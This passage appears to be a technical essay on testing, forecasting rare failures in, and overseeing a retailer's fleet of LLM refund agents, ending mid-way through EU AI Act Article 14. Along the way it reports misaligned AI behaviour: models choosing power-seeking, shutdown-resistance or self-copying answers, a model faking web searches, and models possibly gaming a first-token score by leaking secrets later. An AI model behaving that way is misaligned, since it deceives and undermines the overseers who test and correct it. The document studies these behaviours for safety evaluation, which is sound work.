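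Shrinking a failing test case, which means removing parts that aren't needed to reproduce the fault, is harder with agents than with ordinary programs because an agent may not fail every time it runs the same case. If a fault appears in one run in 20, testers need 59 clean runs of the smaller case to be 95% sure that removing a part made the fault disappear.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, explains that users don't need to write a full specification because the library checks properties directly against a program. They also don't need to work out the right answer to each case. But property-based testing does not supply an operational profile. The generated orders have whatever frequencies the engineer chose, so a run with no failures puts no bound on *p*. It also detects only violations of the stated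 property. An agent that refunds $40 for a coat the customer kept will pass a test that checks only whether the refund exceeds the price.

Metamorphic testing suits decisions that no simple rule can check. An engineer may not know whether a story about a damaged coat justifies a refund, but can say how the decisions on two related stories should compare. The tester takes a real request, changes it in a known way, runs both versions and compares the decisions. Rewording the request or changing the customer's name should not affect the decision. Moving the delivery date from 20 days ago to 45 days ago should not make a refund more likely under a 30-day policy.

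Language models can fail such comparisons badly. Zhao cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that changing only the format of a prompt changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and fairly small, and the result does not show how often real users would write in the formats that lowered its accuracy.

Since the agents' answers may vary by chance, the tester should run each version of a request many times and compare the approval rates. If the agents approve the original request in 90 of 100 runs and a reworded one in 60, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Metamorphic testing gives the retailer a partial oracle where it had none. However, agents that accept the same forged receipt under every wording will pass, because the test only checks whether their answers are consistent.

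In differential testing, the tester gives the agents and a reference system the same input and examines the cases where they disagree. For requests that the written policy settles outright, the reference can be a short program that applies the rules. For other requests, it can be the previous version of the agents or a different model. People then need to judge only the disagreements, but if two versions disagree on one decision in 1,000, the retailer still has 172,800 disagreements a day.

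Many of these disagreements may mean nothing, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, reran recorded coding tasks from a point partway through, using the same model at its least random setting. With one small model, over 90% of the reruns departed from the recording, and with another, about half did. The retailer should therefore run the old version twice on the same inputs and check whether the new version differs from the old one more often than the old one differs from itself. Differential testing also misses any error that both systems share, so a reference built on the same model is a weak check.

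### Shadow testing and the limit of replay

Shadow testing makes the same kind of comparison on live traffic, while the retailer intercepts any action by the new version that would move money or contact a customer. Amazon Web Services tested its new authorization engine this way before relying on it. Because the inputs are live traffic, they match the current operational profile and contain few signs of a test. The retailer still needs an oracle to judge the cases where the two versions disagree. It also learns little about attackers, who will start adapting to the new version only after its release.

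Williams and colleagues used a similar method. They took about 1.3 million recorded ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted various kinds of bad behaviour to forecast their rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, mainly because many of the rates hardly changed.

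The worst forecast was of how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. At the refund fleet's volume, a similar error would mean expecting about 2,900 failures a day and getting 61,000. Most of the error came from differences between the test and live environments, which better engineering might remove. Failures too rare to appear in the sample are a separate problem and need different statistical methods.

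A more basic limitation of replaying an agent's log is that it can't show how people would have responded to a different action. Suppose the old version approved a refund for a damaged coat, and the new version asks the customer for a photograph instead. The log contains no photograph because the old version never asked for one. The customer might have sent a convincing picture, sent a forged one or given up. The retailer can judge whether asking was reasonable, but the rest of the logged conversation would not have happened.

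Small differences between versions soon make much of a log unusable. If the new version chooses a different action at 5% of steps, the log remains valid to the end in 63% of nine-step conversations. If it does so at 20% of steps, the share falls to 13%.

Gonuguntla measured the effect by switching models partway through coding tasks and letting the new model continue for real. When the switch came early, the new model chose a different first action in about three quarters of runs, and only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps that followed still applied. Replay was wrong about all five runs in which either its forecast or the real outcome was a success. The two small models tested solved almost none of the tasks, so five cases are weak evidence about outcomes. The evidence that runs diverge quickly is much stronger because it comes from hundreds of comparisons. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*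 (2026) applies the same reasoning to any component that affects an agent's next action, and recommends running the continuation for real unless someone has validated replay for that component.

A partial statistical remedy is to weight each logged conversation by how likely the new version is to produce it, relative to the old one. If the new version is half as likely as the old one to take each of nine logged actions, the conversation's weight is 1/512. When conversations are long, a few logs dominate the estimate. If the new version takes an action that the old one never took, the retailer has no record to reweight.

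Replay can be inexact even when the actions stay the same. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 matched the originals on every check. Most of the mismatches were in printed messages, and the databases and test verdicts matched in 66 runs. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 runs matched on every check. The retailer should therefore decide which differences matter before it discards a replay.

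Another option is to simulate the missing replies. Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the responses that tools would have given to a coding agent. When that model could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only services, a judge model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. The retailer could simulate customers in a similar way and run whole conversations. But simulated customers can be believable without behaving as real ones do, and the test would be of little use if they sent honest photographs more often than real customers.

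### Limited release

In a limited release, the new version makes real decisions for a small share of customers. This removes the problem of missing replies, because customers respond to what the new version did. The retailer should randomly assign each customer to one version, so that no conversation switches versions partway through.

Failures during a gradual rollout have real consequences, but fewer decisions are affected. If 1% of traffic goes to the new version and a fault makes all its decisions wrong, the retailer makes 20 bad decisions per second instead of 2,000. An operator who notices within a minute has up to 1,200 to undo, compared with up to 120,000 after a full release. Anthropic said it would adopt gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might make its coding agent less capable.

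Some failures will not appear at this scale. A shared database that copes with 20 requests per second from the new version may time out at 2,000. Others take time to appear, and a returned item that never arrives may go unnoticed for weeks. At 1% of traffic, the new version makes about 1.7 million decisions a day, and a day without a failure is still consistent with 300 failures a day across the full fleet. The retailer would need 300 clean days to support a target of one failure a day, but each weekly update would restart the count.

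## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A system can pass a test that it would fail on some other attempts. If the agents refuse a suspicious refund request once, the retailer records a pass, even if the agents would approve the same request on one attempt in 50. Running the request many times lets the retailer estimate how often the agents would approve it.

The share of attempts that fail is an estimate of the request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is *F*(*x*) in Zhao's formula for *p*.

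*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, at its least random setting, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it was sampled 10,000 times per question, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Most of the questions it passed in the single-answer test were therefore ones it would sometimes fail.

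### Three measures of risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They forecast three quantities for a deployment of *n* queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
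- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when the system answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

Suppose the agents have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on each of 10,000 requests. The worst-query risk is 0.01% and no request crosses the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If the agents instead fail 63% of the time on one request and never on the others, the aggregate risk is the same but the worst-query risk is 63%. The retailer should worry more about the second case if customers share tricks, because anyone who finds the bad request can send it again.

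Aggregate risk is not very useful for the refund fleet's ordinary mistakes. If one decision in a million fails, at least one failure a day is practically certain, so the retailer needs to know how many to expect. Aggregate risk is useful for failures so harmful that even one would be unacceptable.

### Extending a line through the highest scores

A test of about 1,000 requests gives the retailer a rough idea of the worst request in 1,000, but the fleet will also meet the worst request in a million. Jones and colleagues estimate its elicitation probability by extrapolation. They first convert each *F* to a score:

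*s* = −ln(−ln *F*)

The score rises with *F* and stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above 1. Let *S*(*s*), the survival function, be the share of requests that score above *s*. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of *S* falls along a straight line:

ln *S*(*s*) = *as* + *b*, where *a* is negative

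The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions, including the Gumbel. The Gumbel's survival function *S* is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(*s* − μ)/β), and μ and β set its position and spread. For high scores, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is nearly ε, so ln *S* is close to the straight line −*s*/β + μ/β.

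Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family in particular because of a loose analogy with how language models improve during training. The main evidence for the straight line is therefore how well it predicts.

Let *Q* be the score that one request in *n* exceeds, so that *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*. Then:

ln(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

−ln *n* = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The formula in Jones and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign for *b*, apparently by mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the method with the sign used here. The retailer converts the forecast score *Q* back into a probability, *F* = e^(−e^(−*Q*)).

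Suppose the retailer samples 999 requests from its logs and runs each one 10,000 times. The fleet could complete these 10 million runs in 83 minutes. The method places the *i*-th highest of *M* scores at a survival of *i*/(*M* + 1), which here is *i*/1,000. The ten highest scores, all invented, are:

| Rank | Elicitation probability, *F* | Score, *s* | ln(rank/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | −1.364 | −6.908 |
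| 2 | 0.0100 | −1.527 | −6.215 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | −1.632 | −5.809 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | −1.709 | −5.521 |
| 5 | 0.0030 | −1.759 | −5.298 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | −1.790 | −5.116 |
| 7 | 0.0020 | −1.827 | −4.962 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | −1.853 | −4.828 |
| 9 | 0.0015 | −1.872 | −4.711 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | −1.894 | −4.605 |

An ordinary least-squares fit of the last column on the scores gives *a* = −4.30 and *b* = −12.81. For a million requests, ln *n* is 13.82, so *Q* = (13.82 − 12.81)/4.30 = 0.235, and *F* is about 0.45.

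| Requests, *n* | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 45% |
| 172.8 million | 79% |

If the agents handled each of the 999 requests only once, they would fail on one of these ten in about one test in 20, so the retailer would probably see no failures. Yet the ten alone add 5.2 in 100,000 to the estimate of *p*, or about 9,000 failures a day. The retailer can learn this from the repeated runs without extrapolating.

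### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. They then divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

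To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from a model's internal probabilities in a single pass. Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal model for comparison, which extrapolates from the mean and spread of all the scores instead of from the ten highest.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

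| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, keyword from that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts are therefore roughly right but some are badly wrong, and a retailer with only one forecast can't easily tell which kind it has.

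The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates and the line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Larger tests also reduced the average error, which was between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 test queries, depending on the size of the deployment.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to what the retailer would do. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and counted those that contained a substance-specific keyword. The average error in the worst-query forecast was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. When no test query produced the keyword more than half the time but some deployment query did, the method predicted this change 75% of the time.

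The experiments on misaligned actions involved no attackers. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions about whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Each system prompt counted as a "query", and the forecast was how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer under the worst prompt.

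A supplier of refund agents to thousands of shops, each with its own instructions, would face a similar question. But the error of 0.06 is probably small partly because the probabilities involved were fairly high, which left little room to be wrong by orders of magnitude. The error was 0.19 on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. Jones and colleagues also caution that how a model chooses between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

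### From 90,000 queries to a day of refunds

The largest deployment in the worst-query tests was 90,000 queries. The refund fleet makes that many decisions in 45 seconds. In a day it makes 172.8 million, or 1,920 times as many. Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000, but the fleet makes 500,000 decisions in about four minutes.

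Those tests also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 999 requests to a full day's requests takes more than five. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

To stay within three orders of magnitude, the retailer would need 172,800 test requests. At 10,000 runs each, that is 1.7 billion runs, over three times the 518 million that would directly support a target of one failure a day. The retailer could do fewer runs by stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the ten worst, as Jones and colleagues suggest. It could also read the probability of an approval from the model in one pass, but probably only if the agents decide without first writing out their reasoning, because that reasoning differs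 from run to run.

The forecast is fragile because it relies on only ten points. If the highest elicitation probability in the example were 5% instead of 2%, the forecast for the worst request in a million would rise from 45% to 73%. Sampling noise alone could cause such a change if each request were run only 100 times, since a request that truly fails 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing five or more times.

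Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts: noise in the highest scores, curvature in the tail, and kinds of input missing from the test. With ten points, the noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw relatively few underestimates. Curvature can make forecasts too high or too low, while a missing kind of input makes them too low.

Suppose three live requests in a million involve an unusual gift card that the agents nearly always refund twice. A sample of 999 requests has only a 0.3% chance of including one, although a day's traffic contains hundreds. Even if the retailer measured the ten highest scores perfectly and they fell exactly on a straight line, its forecast would still miss the gift cards.

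Forecasts based on real prompts can err in this dangerous direction. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. These results make Jones and colleagues' 34% less reassuring, because that figure came from queries that a single model had written following the same instructions.

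The method also assumes that live requests follow the same distribution as the test, so drift and adaptive attackers undermine it too. Even a rewording not meant as an attack can change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful question. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer one of the original questions harmfully about once in eight million attempts, but would answer the worst paraphrase of that question harmfully 28% of the time.

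### Making failures more common in the test

Importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation. The tester draws risky inputs more often than they occur in live use, then corrects for the difference. If the retailer tests a certain kind of damage claim 100 times as often as customers send it, each failure on such a claim counts as one hundredth of a failure. In general, a failure on input *x* gets a weight of *P*(*x*)/*R*(*x*), where *P* is the live distribution and *R* is the test distribution. The estimate is correct on average as long as every possible failure has some chance of appearing under *R*.

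Before Jones and colleagues' work, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random text would make a model output a particular next token (a word or part of a word), with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, and Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and each output was a single token, so the task was very different from a refund conversation.

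More recently, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to larger models. Kim and colleagues generated many versions of school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily; for example, 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. By learning where failures cluster and sampling there, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling would for an equally precise estimate.

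Refund requests also have prices, dates and discounts that a program can vary, so the retailer might find similar clusters. However, Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to support an estimate. The 156-fold gain therefore comes from a case where failures were rare but still observed, and the retailer's target requires wrong payments to be far rarer than that.

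Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure the elicitation probability, the computationally demanding step in forecasting. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweight the results to correct for the change. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, which a retailer renting a commercial model won't have.

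*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's responses. It estimates a small probability by multiplying a chain of larger ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those produces a much longer one, six such steps give a probability of one in a million. At each step, the method searches near the prompts that gave the most severe results so far. The method was used to estimate how often 12 models would produce excessively long replies, in some cases with only 200 evaluations.

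The prompts, though, come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues state that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. They can help the retailer compare two models, but not set a failure budget. Williams and colleagues' replay of real conversations, by contrast, matches live use but has too little data when failures are very rare.

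Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling deliberately causes many severe failures, which could be dangerous even in an evaluation. This is less of a concern for refunds, because the retailer can test in a copy of its systems where no money moves. A more serious problem for the retailer is finding inputs that fail. If the search never reaches the odd gift card, importance sampling will miss it, just as the fitted line does.

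### Training agents to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set's highest scores, measure its error on the deployment's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would raise a score, and penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

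The main language experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training on 33 passwords cut the squared forecast error on seven new ones by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly eight. Training that simply lowered every risk score cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

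In a second experiment, a software agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum added a statistical correction to both forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

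The gain was smaller on real prompts. For the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets. Earlier runs on the same prompts had damaged the model so badly that it no longer gave normal replies.

Training against a score can also make the score misleading. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models and found 388 leaks before training and none afterwards. The retailer would need a similar check that was not used in training, such as looking for wrong refunds later in a conversation.

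The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, and most of the tasks were artificial. Training the method also requires scoring deployment-sized sets of inputs, which forecasting is supposed to avoid. The method would be useful mainly to a retailer that could train its own model and then needed many forecasts from small tests, such as one for each country where it opened a shop.

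## Deciding how many outputs people can check

The usual safeguard against failures that tests and forecasts miss is to have people check the agents' work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three human roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

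A reviewer who takes 30 seconds to check a refund decision and spends seven hours a day checking can review 840 decisions a day. The refund fleet makes 172.8 million a day, so checking every decision would take about 206,000 reviewers working seven days a week. Thirty seconds is optimistic for a case with a long conversation and a photograph. At two minutes per decision, the retailer would need about 823,000 reviewers.

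A team of ten is more realistic. At 30 seconds a case they check 8,400 decisions a day, or about one in 20,600.

### What a random sample can find

If the ten reviewers pick their cases at random, every failure has the same chance of being in the sample, *f* = 1/20,600. Let *m* be the average number of failures that occur up to and including the first one that a reviewer sees. The first failure counts as one, and with probability 1 − *f* the reviewers miss it and the wait starts again:

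*m* = 1 + (1 − *f*)*m*

Solving this gives *m* = 1/*f*, so on average the agents fail in a given way 20,600 times before one of those failures reaches a reviewer. If one decision in a million fails in that way, the fleet produces 173 such failures a day and the average wait is 119 days. There is a one in 20 chance that the wait lasts nearly a year.

| Failure probability per decision | Failures per day in the fleet | Average wait until a reviewer sees one |
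|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 3.5 million | 2.5 working minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 172,800 | 50 working minutes |
| 1 in a million | 173 | 119 days |
| 5.8 in a billion | 1 | 56 years |

Ten reviewers need 119 days to read a million decisions, however fast the fleet works. But a slower fleet does less damage in that time. A fleet that makes 20 decisions per second would have failed about 206 times by then instead of 20,600.

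The same sample measures common errors precisely. Suppose the reviewers find a badly worded message in 168 of the 8,400 decisions they check that day, or 2%. The standard error of a proportion *q* in a random sample of *n* cases is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), which here is 0.15 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%.

The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so ten people can measure this error rate as precisely for 172.8 million decisions as for one million. They would also notice quickly if an update raised the rate to 3%, because on the first day they would find about 252 bad messages instead of 168, far more than chance would plausibly explain. Ten reviewers can therefore enforce a limit on clumsy wording, but they have almost no chance of enforcing a limit of one wrong payment a year.

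### Giving costly decisions more attention

A simple random sample gives a clumsy apology the same chance of review as a $4,000 refund. If 0.8% of decisions are irreversible payments, as assumed earlier, only about 67 of the 8,400 sampled decisions will be irreversible payments. Checking all 1.4 million irreversible payments made each day would take about 1,650 reviewers.

Ten reviewers could check the 8,400 largest irreversible payments, or about one in 165. This would protect the retailer against its most expensive mistakes, especially if the reviewers check each payment before it is sent. But the retailer would learn nothing about smaller payments, and a fraudster who discovers that staff check refunds above $1,000 can ask for $990.

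Weighted sampling gives every decision some chance of review, and a higher chance where a mistake would do more harm. Suppose the retailer assigns half of its 8,400 checks to irreversible payments and half to everything else. Reviewers see one in 329 of those payments and one in 40,814 of the other decisions. On one day, they find 6 failures among the payments and 21 among the rest.

The raw failure rate in the sample is 27 out of 8,400, or 0.32%. This is too low, because half the sample consists of payments, where the agents happened to make fewer mistakes. The retailer can correct for this by counting each failure as the number of decisions it represents:

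6 × 329 + 21 × 40,814 ≈ 859,000 failures, or 0.50% of the day's decisions

The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. A failure with probability π of being sampled counts as 1/π if a reviewer sees it and as zero otherwise, so its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1. These averages add up to the true number of failures whatever sampling probabilities the retailer chose, as long as none is zero. The $1,000 threshold breaks that condition. Importance sampling uses the same correction for test inputs.

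An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. If the retailer checked only one ordinary message in 10 million, each bad message it found would count as 10 million failures. The average over many years would be correct, but the estimate for any one week would be useless.

Auditors often weight their samples by the amount of money involved. Suppose the 1.4 million irreversible payments average $60, or about $84 million a day, and the retailer divides all 8,400 checks among them in proportion to their value. A payment's chance of review is then its value divided by $10,000. A $40 refund has a 0.4% chance, a $4,000 refund has a 40% chance, and a reviewer always sees a payment of $10,000. Each entirely wrong payment found in the sample represents $10,000 paid out by mistake, so finding five in a day suggests a loss of about $50,000.

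Reviewers can also check the rules and changes that produce the decisions. A new sentence in the agents' instructions affects every decision the fleet makes, and ten reviewers could spend a total of 70 working hours on it in one day. They could read it alongside a sample of shadow-test cases in which the old and new versions disagreed. If the new sentence were an instruction to trust customers' photographs, the reviewers might ask about forged ones before the fleet had paid out on any.

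There is some evidence that people push back more at this level. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. This does not prove that users read plans more carefully, because plans may need more correction than individual actions do. Reviews of changes can also miss errors. Anthropic's code review missed the bug that made the agent lose its reasoning in idle sessions.

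### How well people check automated decisions

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see, but research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, suggests they may not. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A refund reviewer could agree with an agent's bad reasoning or overlook a forged receipt that the agent never mentioned.

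Many coding agents ask a person for permission before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 the company reported a figure of 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless. If 99% of the commands are safe, a perfectly careful user will accept 99% of them. To find out whether people notice the unsafe commands, someone has to know which ones are unsafe.

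Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

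Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which it used to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than working engineers would. Still, 13.6% is low for commands Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous. Refund failures are often subtler, although trained refund staff might do better than software testers surprised by a single bad request.

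If the retailer's reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the failures they saw, they would take an average of 875 days to recognise a one-in-a-million failure, up from 119. By then, the agents would have failed that way about 151,000 times.

Failures are probably even harder to detect when they are rare. Every tester in Anthropic's study encountered a dangerous command within one session. A refund reviewer who checks 840 random decisions a day would encounter a one-in-a-million failure about once in 1,190 working days, or nearly five years. The study does not separate the effects of rarity and tiredness, since both increase with the number of safe requests. Nobody knows how far detection would fall over five years of correct decisions.

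Results outside coding are more mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it did not measure how often either group would overlook a problem the AI had not flagged.

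*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. This is a good reason for the retailer to use experienced refund staff and not to assume that they would perform as badly as Anthropic's testers.

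Expertise does not remove the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may repeat the agent's mistake.

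One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see what the agent did. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, but deciding independently takes longer. If each decision takes two minutes instead of 30 seconds, a reviewer handles 210 cases a day instead of 840. The team then finds more failures only if its detection rate more than quadruples, from 13.6% to over 54%.

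How well people check outputs also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If rejecting a refund requires a written explanation and approving it takes one click, the retailer should expect too many approvals.

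The retailer can measure what share of failures its reviewers catch by planting known failures among their cases, much as Anthropic did. Suppose it plants 420 a day and the reviewers catch 252, or 60%. If they also find 90 real failures, the sample probably contained about 150. This estimate is reliable only if the planted failures are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted failures are too obvious, the retailer will overestimate the share of real failures its reviewers catch.

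### The case for keeping people

In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. The study gives little reason to keep a person checking long series of requests for known kinds of danger.

People are more useful for noticing problems that the written requirements don't cover, such as a gift card refunded twice when no rule forbids it. A reviewer who notices the second refund can ask whether the retailer wants to allow it and propose a new rule. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly argue that limits on what agents can do work only against failures that someone has predicted.

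Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that some judgements require knowledge of the field. Their example is a bank whose AI agents check new clients for compliance risks. When a system flags one of the agents' decisions, a person still has to decide whether it was defensible or discriminatory. Reviewers who spend their day clearing false alarms will have little time for these judgements.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its earlier article, it reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, and acknowledges that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully examines every action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the check for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the agent's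 work affects other teams. He can review those actions carefully because he has far fewer to check.

Keeping people involved also makes it possible to assign responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who approves a case every 30 seconds barely meets this condition, but a manager who sets the refund limits, reads the weekly error estimates and can shut down the fleet has a much stronger claim to meet it.

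### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The refund fleet probably falls outside that class. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists the main areas covered, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and ordinary shop refunds are not among them. The high-risk class also includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A bank that used a similar fleet to assess people's credit would probably be covered, and adding a human reviewer would not exempt it, because the draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification.

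The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the starting date for systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and sets it at 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An operator that updates its agents every week would need to know which updates count as significant. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

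According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
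- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the outputs correctly;
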